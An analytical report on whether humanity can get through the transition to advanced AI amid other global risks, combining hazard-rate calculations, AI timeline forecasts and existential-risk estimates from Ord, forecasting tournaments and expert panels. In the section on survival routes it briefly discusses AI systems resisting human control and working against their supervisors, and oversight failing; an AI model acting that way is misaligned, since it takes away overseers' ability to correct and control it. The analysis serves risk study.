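# Whether humanity can survive the transition to advanced AI, given the other global risks it faces

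## What it means to survive the transition

The transition to advanced AI is the period from today until AI matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work and society has reached a stable, secure arrangement with it. Most writing on the dangers of this period concerns the AI itself. But there are also thousands of nuclear warheads, laboratories that can alter pathogens, a warming climate and governments of very uneven competence, and any of these could go badly wrong first. Whether humanity can survive the transition depends on all of these dangers together. It also depends on what "survive" means, since the word covers several quite different outcomes.

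### A period with no agreed end

Nobody has agreed on when the transition ends, partly because forecasters use different thresholds for the arrival of advanced AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), an essay on whether humanity would be safer if AI came later, lists several. A 2014 survey asked experts about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Other forecasters ask about "transformative AI", AI that brings a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which historians could probably date only in retrospect. Others ask about superintelligence, AI far beyond the human level. The median respondent in the 2014 survey put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of human-level machines and 75% within thirty. Two people could therefore agree on when human-level AI will arrive and still disagree by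 decades about superintelligence.

The secure arrangement is harder to date. On a strict reading, society reaches it only by becoming what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again" in his book *The Precipice* (excerpted in the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us*). Ord expects humanity to be tested for the next few centuries. A looser reading might require only a few decades without a serious AI accident or a war over AI, though a truce that has held for thirty years can still fail. People living at the time could not be certain that the transition was over.

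### Four outcomes under one word

Extinction is the plainest way of failing to survive, but even extinction must be defined carefully. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) starts with the extinction of the human species and finds two problems with that definition. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the disaster must be dying out early. And replacement by another kind of being need not be a disaster, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

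Humanity could also survive but permanently lose nearly all of its potential. Ord gave two examples in an interview with Andy Fitch: a ruined environment in which the survivors remain foragers forever, and "a world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. The standard definition of an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied in *Existential Risks* (2002), includes both human extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

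Collapse is the loss of the institutions, industry and trade that support modern life over most of the world, and it is existential only if it is permanent. If the survivors rebuild, it was a global catastrophe, an event that does serious damage worldwide. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in their research review, *Extinction of the human species*, that global catastrophe has no precise threshold, so any figure for its likelihood depends on where its author drew the line. Bostrom called disasters of this kind "endurable", giving as examples a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, but added that endurable did not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, nonetheless objects to the moral priorities of a scheme that puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category and excludes genocide from existential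 risk by definition. Survivors who rebuild may also have to face the arrival of advanced AI again, especially after what the philosopher William MacAskill calls a catastrophic setback, a return to the technology of a century or more earlier.

Institutions can also fail without a collapse. People and most power stations and factories could survive while governments and international bodies become too weak or too distrusted to make and enforce decisions about a powerful technology. The usual definitions have no name for this condition. The closest idea in the literature is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2024 hypothesis, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that harms from AI slowly erode economic and political structures until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. A war or a pandemic could also weaken these structures before the most powerful AI arrives.

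### One war, several verdicts

The worst effects of a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably come through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities enters the upper atmosphere and dims sunlight for years, causing harvests to fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one estimate of more than 5 billion deaths from such a war, but also cite a rival modelling team that expects much less soot and milder effects.

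If the high estimate is right, some three billion people would still be alive after the war, so humanity would have survived in the sense of avoiding extinction. Nobody could know for a long time whether it had kept its potential, and the first year after the war might look the same either way. The war would count as a global catastrophe if industry returned after two centuries, but as an existential catastrophe if advanced technological civilisation never re-emerged, which is one of Greaves's examples.

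Greaves considers a way around this, which is to define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). Suppose that the war cut humanity's chance of ever recovering to one in ten. On this definition, it would count as an existential catastrophe straight away, even if the survivors later rebuilt. A definition based on what humanity actually loses is also defensible, but on that definition a full recovery would mean that no existential catastrophe had taken place.

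If the low estimate is right, harvests shrink but don't fail, and countries far from the fighting keep their electricity and universities. There is no extinction, no permanent loss and perhaps no worldwide collapse. But the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, may have lost much of its government, and the remaining governments must deal with refugees and food supplies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely undermine the world's ability to respond to other threats. Humanity would have survived in a demographer's sense, but the outcome might well count as failure if survival means that society can still bring the transition to a secure end.

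### State risk, transition risk and the hazard rate

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Living with nuclear arsenals is an example, since every further year brings another chance that leaders will mishandle a crisis. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, and humanity incurs it once. The usual example is deploying superintelligence. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a state risk gives people a reason to leave the vulnerable condition soon. With a transition risk, there is no general presumption for or against delay, and the right pace depends on the particular danger.

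The hazard rate puts a number on a state risk. It is the probability per year that a given catastrophe happens, if it has not happened already. Where the rate has a constant value $\mu$, the chance of getting through $t$ years is

$$P(\text{survive } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\mu t}.$$

At a hypothetical risk of 1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten years, 74% for thirty years and 37% for a century. These odds depend on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years, so halving either one helps equally.

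In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this formula in reverse to put an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. This estimate could be biased, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record. The researchers modelled that bias and found that it could badly distort their strictest bound only if observers needed a long and nearly fixed stretch of time to develop, which they thought implausible.

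No comparable record exists for the dangers that people have made. At a 1% yearly rate of all-out nuclear war, humanity would have had about a 44% chance of avoiding one during its 81 years with nuclear weapons. The absence of such a war since 1945 therefore doesn't rule out a rate that would be alarming over a century. There is also little reason to think the rate has been constant, since 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, was much more dangerous than most years. The formula still works if $\mu$ is the average rate over the period, but someone has to estimate that average.

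In the simplest picture, surviving the transition means surviving the wait for superintelligence and then surviving its arrival. If $s$ is the chance that the arrival ends in catastrophe, the chance of surviving both is $e^{-\mu t}(1-s)$. With the invented 1% rate, a thirty-year wait and $s$ at 10%, that chance is about 67%.

The picture is too simple in at least two ways. It treats every catastrophe during the wait as final, although people may survive one and reach the step in worse condition. It also assumes that AI arrives in a single step. The EA Forum entry offers AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, which seems right for a sudden leap to superintelligence. But if Kasirzadeh is right about slow erosion, part of the danger from AI builds up year by year, much as the nuclear danger does, and a long transition would be risky even without a dramatic step.

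### Where the question came from

People have imagined the end of humanity for centuries, but the fear that humanity might soon cause it took hold after 1945. Ord told Fitch that for most of human history the risks were natural, such as asteroids, and that the atomic bomb first raised the risks people pose to themselves above the natural level. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a joint manifesto that nuclear war might end the human race. Nuclear weapons dominated the subject for decades. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees widened it to include the misuse of biology and other new technologies.

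Five years later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed a chapter called "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" to the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Its title reflects the problem that advanced AI might be a catastrophe and might also be the means of preventing others. Bostrom devoted a whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014), to the danger from AI, and in it he set out the distinction between state risks and step risks. Miles Brundage reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015).

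In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom. He surveyed natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI in a single account, and put the total existential risk over the coming century at one in six. He also emphasized risk factors, which are conditions, such as war between great powers, that may not destroy humanity's potential themselves but make it more likely that something else will. He told Fitch that researchers tend to study the dangers separately, and that people who work on broader social problems are seen as doing something different. Risk factors make that division hard to defend, because a war that everyone expects humanity to survive may still affect how the transition to advanced AI turns out.

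### The question in late 2026

Expectations about AI have changed a lot in ten years. A 2016 survey of more than three hundred machine-learning researchers, which Ord described to Fitch, gave on average an even chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In March 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins reported that a rapidly growing number of research leaders thought human-level general AI feasible within decades or even years. The seriousness of the danger is still disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) answers a critic who doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of, partly by citing the 2023 statement in which many leading researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Meanwhile, world politics has become less favourable to a careful transition.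 In his 2024 lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change was falling but that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

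## Why handling AI well depends on society staying intact

Most proposals for making advanced AI safe take a functioning world for granted. Legislatures have to write rules and regulators have to enforce them. Engineers need laboratories with electricity and trained staff to test the systems, and rival governments have to believe at least some of one another's promises. Anyone who wants AI to go well therefore has a reason to care about the other catastrophes too. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

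1. Handling advanced AI well requires working governments, laboratories, experts and some trust between countries.
2. A catastrophe could destroy or cripple these before society has reached a secure arrangement with AI.
3. A society damaged in this way would be less likely to handle AI well than one that had stayed intact.
4. Preventing such a catastrophe is therefore part of handling AI well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader version of the point in his 2008 chapter. He argued that hominids survived for a million years only because they had no hydrogen bombs or laboratories for making superviruses, and that a species that has them must reduce every risk it faces to nearly zero to survive.

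How far the first premise holds depends on how humanity would survive the danger from AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four ways this could happen. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. With alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. With oversight, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

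A ban on advanced AI needs governments that can agree on it and enforce it, for instance by monitoring the specialised chips that large models need, which are scarce and very hard to manufacture. Oversight needs people who keep watching for as long as dangerous systems exist. Alignment needs research, unless the systems' goals turn out to be harmless by luck. If AI progress hits a technical plateau, people need to do very little, as Cappelen and colleagues note, though in that case AI was never the existential danger. Handling AI well therefore doesn't strictly require an intact society, because a broken one might be lucky, but the argument still works if functioning institutions only make success much more likely.

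The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a catastrophe would also set back the companies building AI and might change how cautious the survivors were.

### The formula

The chance of a good outcome splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{good}) = P(\text{intact}) \times P(\text{good if intact}) + P(\text{damaged}) \times P(\text{good if damaged}).$$

$P(\text{intact})$ is the chance that governments, laboratories and international relations keep working well enough until the transition is over, and $P(\text{damaged})$ is the chance that they don't. $P(\text{good if intact})$ is the chance that a functioning society handles AI well, and nearly all AI safety research is an attempt to raise it. $P(\text{good if damaged})$ is the chance that a society disabled by a catastrophe handles AI well.

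This is an ordinary rule of probability and holds whatever numbers go into it. Rearranging it makes the argument easier to see:

$$P(\text{good}) = P(\text{good if intact}) - P(\text{damaged}) \times \big[P(\text{good if intact}) - P(\text{good if damaged})\big].$$

The term after the minus sign is the amount by which the other catastrophes reduce the chance of a good outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that an intact society has an 80% chance of handling AI well and a damaged one has a 40% chance. Each increase of ten percentage points in $P(\text{damaged})$ then lowers the chance of a good outcome by four points. If the catastrophe is extinction, $P(\text{good if damaged})$ is zero and the same increase lowers the chance by eight points. If damage made no difference to how well people handled AI, the bracket would be zero and the argument would fail.

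Classifying society as either "intact" or "damaged" is crude, since a nuclear war might spare distant countries and a pandemic could kill millions while barely interrupting chip production. Adding a term for each degree of damage could give more precision, but it would require estimating more quantities that nobody has measured.

### Waits of 5, 25 and 100 years

Ord's figures provide one possible hazard rate for estimating $P(\text{damaged})$. Alongside his total of one in six for the coming century, he put the existential risk from AI at one in ten, both of them his own considered judgements. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the chance of avoiding the AI catastrophe multiplied by the chance of avoiding the rest. The risk from everything except AI is therefore

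$$1 - \frac{1 - 1/6}{1 - 1/10} \approx 7.4\%$$

over a century, or about 0.077% a year.

That figure is too narrow for the argument because it leaves out catastrophes from which humanity would eventually recover. The table therefore also includes an assumed 0.5% yearly chance, or about one every two hundred years, of a catastrophe that disables society but leaves survivors. No data support this rate. The columns of points lost assume that the chance of handling AI well is the invented 80% for an intact society, 40% after survivable damage, and zero after an existential catastrophe.

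| Length of wait | Existential catastrophe, at the rate derived from Ord | Points lost | Disabling but survivable catastrophe, at the assumed 0.5% a year | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.4% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 25 years | 1.9% | 1.5 | 11.8% | 4.7 |
| 100 years | 7.4% | 5.9 | 39.4% | 15.8 |

The assumed hazard lowers the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point over five years, but over a century it would be one of the main obstacles to a good outcome. The yearly rate matters about as much as the length of the wait. Over 25 years, a yearly hazard of 0.1% gives a 2.5% chance of damage, and a hazard of 1% gives 22%.

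### How long the wait might be

Predicted dates for advanced AI have moved much earlier during 2026, and the earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The easiest milestone it tracks is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

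By August the AI Futures Project had a new way of estimating that date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that programmers already worked at twice their unaided speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would correspond to an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

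$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives a date in about May 2028. Extrapolations from company revenue and from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates. The group was still very uncertain. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, put only 60% on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, and all the forecasts assumed that progress would go as fast as is technically feasible.

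Three months later the forecast dates moved again. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

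All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company would then prefer a staff of only AI researchers to the world's best human team working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. That milestone is the closest to what this report means by advanced AI.

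This forecast calls for caution. A single outside estimate for one company prompted most of the change, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their methods also disagree by more than a year. The full model gives February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while an extrapolation from employees' reports gives mid-2028. However, a warning from Anthropic itself is consistent with METR's estimate. *AI #193*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an amended share-offering document in which the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

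Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In early 2026, the community on Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of nearly two thousand people, gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By late July, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system. In 2020, the same community had expected to wait about fifty years.

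The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which the institute says is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how such predictions could be scored, describes the panel's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to tell next year whether he was right.

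These dates therefore differ partly because people are forecasting different things, but Lifland and colleagues use a definition of top-expert AI at least as strict as the panel's and still expect it about twenty years sooner. Timing explains a little of this, since the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, months before METR's estimate. Recent track records also favour the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. However, eighteen months is a short test, and people who are right about the next set of models may still be wrong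 about the last obstacles to fully general AI.

The table applies the two hazard rates to these dates, counting from late 2026.

| Forecast | Approximate wait | Rate derived from Ord | Assumed 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, even odds by about the end of 2027 | 1 year | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Metaculus, October 2032 | 6 years | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2050 | 24 years | 1.8% | 11.3% |

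At the assumed rate, the exposure before advanced AI arrives is more than twenty times larger on the panel's date than on that of Lifland and colleagues. Someone who believes the short forecast has little reason to expect a war or pandemic first. But few people should be certain of either date, and giving them even odds puts the exposure at about 6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the long forecast is right. A deliberate pause, which Lifland and colleagues call for, would also add to the exposure by lengthening the wait.

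### After advanced AI arrives

The figures above cover only the period before advanced AI appears, but the secure arrangement that ends the transition may come much later. If it came twenty-five years after AI, the chance of a disabling catastrophe in between would be 12% at the assumed rate, unless AI itself changed that rate.

Society might need its institutions even more during those years than before. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a regulation or a shutdown switch. Each leaves a small risk, and these risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. Better AI might improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety and danger to advance unevenly, with dangerous periods whenever a new capability arrives before anyone has learned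 to control it. A war during one of these periods could remove the supervisors and regulators when they are most needed. Short timelines therefore reduce the risk that society will already be broken when advanced AI arrives, but they do much less to reduce the risk that it will break while it still has to control the AI.

### Hazards that move together

The calculations assume a constant hazard, but the years around the arrival of advanced AI may be unusually dangerous. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft could lead to a military crisis, as could one government's fear that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. At a hypothetical annual hazard of 5%, a short wait would offer little protection, because two years would carry about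 the same risk as twenty years at 0.5%, roughly one in ten.

The 7.4% derived from Ord's figures also assumes that AI catastrophes and other catastrophes are independent, which is doubtful. The risk from everything except AI equals the total risk, minus the AI risk, plus the chance that both kinds of catastrophe happen together. That gives 6.7% if they never coincide and 16.7% if an AI catastrophe only ever happens alongside another one, for instance because governments deploy dangerous systems in the middle of a war. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and the closer it is to 16.7%, the stronger the case for treating the dangers as one problem.

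But a connection between the dangers can also weaken the case. The same competence that keeps countries out of wars may help them manage AI. Suppose that luck alone prevents a war between two badly governed powers that distrust each other. The world stays intact, but its prospects with AI are worse than those of an average intact world, so avoiding the war gains less than the forty points in the example. If the two powers avoid the war by learning to verify each other's promises, the gain could be larger than forty points, because the same habits would help them with an agreement on AI. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases because it relates the probabilities to one another without including what changed them.

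### Where the next unit of effort should go

Even if the conclusion is true, whether people who worry about AI should switch to preventing wars and pandemics still depends on how much good an additional year of work, or an additional million dollars, would do there. AI safety research also needs electricity, but nobody thinks safety researchers should run power stations, because other people already do that well enough.

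The formula can at least compare proportionally equal improvements. Using the invented figures of 80% and 40%, we can compare cutting the yearly hazard of a disabling catastrophe by a tenth with cutting the chance that an intact society mishandles AI by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the wait for advanced AI is five years, the AI improvement adds about twenty times as much to the chance of a good outcome as the cut in catastrophe risk does. If the wait is 25 years, it adds four times as much, and over a century the two are about equal. So with short timelines the precondition argument, though valid, gives most people little reason to change what they work on.

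This comparison leaves out how much money and work each improvement would take. If nearly everyone with the relevant skills already worked on AI safety, the next tenth of improvement there might take a great deal of both, while an easy, inexpensive measure against pandemics was neglected. A nuclear engineer or a virologist may also have far more to offer outside AI. The formula also doesn't count the lives that preventing a war or pandemic would save, which are reason enough to prevent one whatever happens with AI.

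### What an intact society still has to solve

Keeping society intact raises $P(\text{intact})$ but doesn't change $P(\text{good if intact})$. *AI Survival Stories* examines four routes by which a functioning humanity could survive advanced AI, and finds serious obstacles on each. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices as ways of not surviving. They don't count AI having political control over humanity, so survival in their sense is a lower bar than a good outcome.

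They give two reasons not to count on a technical plateau to prevent disaster. Human-level AI could be used to improve AI, and superintelligence may not be necessary for disaster, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be enough. They concede that the methods behind today's language models may stop yielding progress, but they are asking about a period of a few thousand years, so a delay of some decades would not settle the question. METR's estimate of how much AI already contributes to AI research makes an early plateau seem less likely.

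A ban has to overcome disagreement about the danger, the rewards of going ahead, and a race in which each competitor gains by continuing while everybody shares the risk. Alignment needs only AI that is indifferent to humanity, but even that is hard to achieve, because most goals take resources that people also want, and an AI may resist human control whatever its goals are. Companies also want AI that is commercially useful, so if one built an AI that harmlessly left for space, its engineers would then build one that stayed and did useful work. Oversight faces a similar pressure, because developers whose system seems safe have more reason to build a more powerful one.

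Cappelen and colleagues then treat the four routes as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. They estimate each layer's chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the chances of failure. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk of destruction is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Someone who mainly trusts alignment might give it a 50% chance of working, oversight 40%, a ban 20% and a technical plateau 10%, which makes the risk 21.6%.

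These results follow from the chosen inputs, so they aren't independent evidence about the risk, and the inputs are hard to choose well. Anyone estimating the chance that oversight works has to assume that alignment has already failed, and so that the AI systems may be working against their supervisors. Forgetting this makes the estimate too optimistic. The exercise is still a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the danger is negligible, since a risk of one in ten thousand requires 90% confidence four times over.

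A safer world may not always be better placed to ban advanced AI. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade governments to act where argument had failed. They imagine a safety measure that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody then sees a reason to halt development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. To persuade governments, though, the accident would have to be clearly an AI system's fault and have a cause that engineers could not easily fix. A nuclear war over a border or a pandemic from an animal market would do the damage without giving governments a reason to ban AI.

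The estimates for the four layers also limit how much staying intact can improve humanity's chances. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gives an undamaged humanity a 34% chance of surviving AI. The assumption most generous to the precondition argument is that a disabling catastrophe would reduce that chance to zero. On that assumption, complete protection against every other catastrophe for 25 years, at the assumed hazard, would raise the pessimist's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival from 30% to 34%. It would raise the estimate of someone who gives each layer 50% from 83% to 94%. People who expect AI to go badly anyway therefore have less AI-related reason to worry about other catastrophes happening first.

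## How likely the other catastrophes are

The 0.5% yearly hazard in the previous section was an assumption. A better estimate is hard to make because most of these catastrophes, such as nuclear winter or an engineered plague, have never happened. Researchers have therefore relied on the judgement of one well-informed person, a tournament among forecasters, or a panel of experts. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war are fairly close together, but for engineered pandemics the highest estimate is more than three hundred times the lowest.

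### One philosopher's estimates

The best-known estimates are Toby Ord's, from *The Precipice*. He put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He put all natural dangers together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. He added 1 in 30 for human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for the remaining known ones, for a total of 1 in 6. On his figures, the risk from everything except AI is about 7.4%, and almost all of it comes from engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has studied much. Nuclear war and climate change together contribute about 0.2 percentage points.

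Ord did not calculate these numbers from a formula. For AI, he started from roughly even odds that machines would surpass humans within the century, so his 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance of disaster if they do. Someone who keeps the 1 in 5 but now thinks such machines are almost certain to arrive this century would have to put the overall risk close to 1 in 5. He also assumed that people will respond to the dangers as they become clearer, and would have put the risk higher otherwise.

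Ord warned readers against treating his estimates as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that they are meant to "show the right order of magnitude". The essay also raises the concern that people will anchor on his numbers, starting from 1 in 6 and adjusting too little. The arithmetic in the previous section is imprecise too. It starts from a figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, so its result can't be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

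In his 2024 lecture, Ord said only whether each risk had risen or fallen, because he had rounded his original figures too coarsely to show the changes. He thought climate risk had fallen for two reasons. The world is no longer on the path of very high emissions that many of the most dire predictions assumed. Climate scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. A reader of the lecture's forum copy objected that the same scientists now expect serious damage at lower temperatures than before, but still guessed that the fall in expected warming mattered more.

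Ord thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the likely arms race, and the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from the field, which had relied on it for about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. His estimate had been as low as 1 in 1,000 partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

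Ord saw large changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. Scientists had developed several Covid vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected at least two, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. In AI, language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies had started to race each other. Ord was also somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. This is less reassuring now, because companies have since been turning them into agents.

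### A tournament among forecasters

One person's judgement may be unusual, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked many people for forecasts and had them debate the questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then discussed them in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally saw the reasoning of other teams.

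It is hard to reward people for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100 or, in the case of extinction, when nobody would be left to reward. The organisers therefore scored participants on dozens of shorter-run questions, and on the distant ones rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave credit for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The weakness is that predicting a group's opinion takes a different skill from predicting the future, and the whole group may be wrong.

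*How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) explains that the organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to 5,000 people or fewer. The catastrophe threshold is very high. A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, about thirty times the 25 million or more deaths that Ord attributes to Covid. The Second World War would not have counted, because it killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, over six years.

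*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Much of the gap came from AI, where the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% and the superforecasters at about 2%. For a nuclear catastrophe, the medians were 8% and 4%. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction.

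The two groups barely moved closer together over months of argument, although the organisers had hoped they would. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) described this as a scientific puzzle, since the participants had exchanged millions of words and had a financial reason to learn from each other. The institute tried again in 2023 with eleven people who worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% among the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such damage.

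How a question is asked can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. The tournament's researchers also surveyed members of the public. Those who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction risk by 2100. Another group first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. Professional forecasters are more used to small probabilities than the public, but they get no more feedback than anyone else on whether an extinction risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

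By 2025, enough of the short-run questions had answers for the institute to check the forecasts. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that summer.

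This is evidence against the superforecasters' low figure for AI, because several of them had reasoned that dangerous systems were a long way off. It is much weaker evidence about their figures for nuclear war or disease. The people with the best short-run scores also did not cluster at either end of the range on extinction, so the follow-up gives no way to choose between 1% and 6%.

### Assessments by expert panels

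Governments and medical journals have preferred to convene panels. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of risks that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and the research organisation RAND carried it out. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, AI, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. RAND judged that human activity was increasing the first four risks and that the other two were holding steady. It treated AI partly as something that could make the other dangers worse. It did not combine the six into one probability. Knowing the direction of each risk and the evidence for it may be more useful than a total to a government department deciding what to prepare for, but it doesn't give a value for $P(\text{damaged})$.

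The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health reported in October 2026 after about three years of work. Its 35 members identified 17 threats and measured each in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs, which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, they modelled a best and a worst plausible future up to 2100 and took the difference as the loss that good policy could avoid. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that obesity had the largest avoidable loss, at 23.1 billion DALYs, equal to about 46 Covid pandemics. The list also includes climate change, naturally occurring pandemics, conventional war and the collapse of health aid.

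The commission singled out two threats, nuclear war followed by famine and malicious AI, for their "extinction potential". It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely before 2100. It also omitted mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

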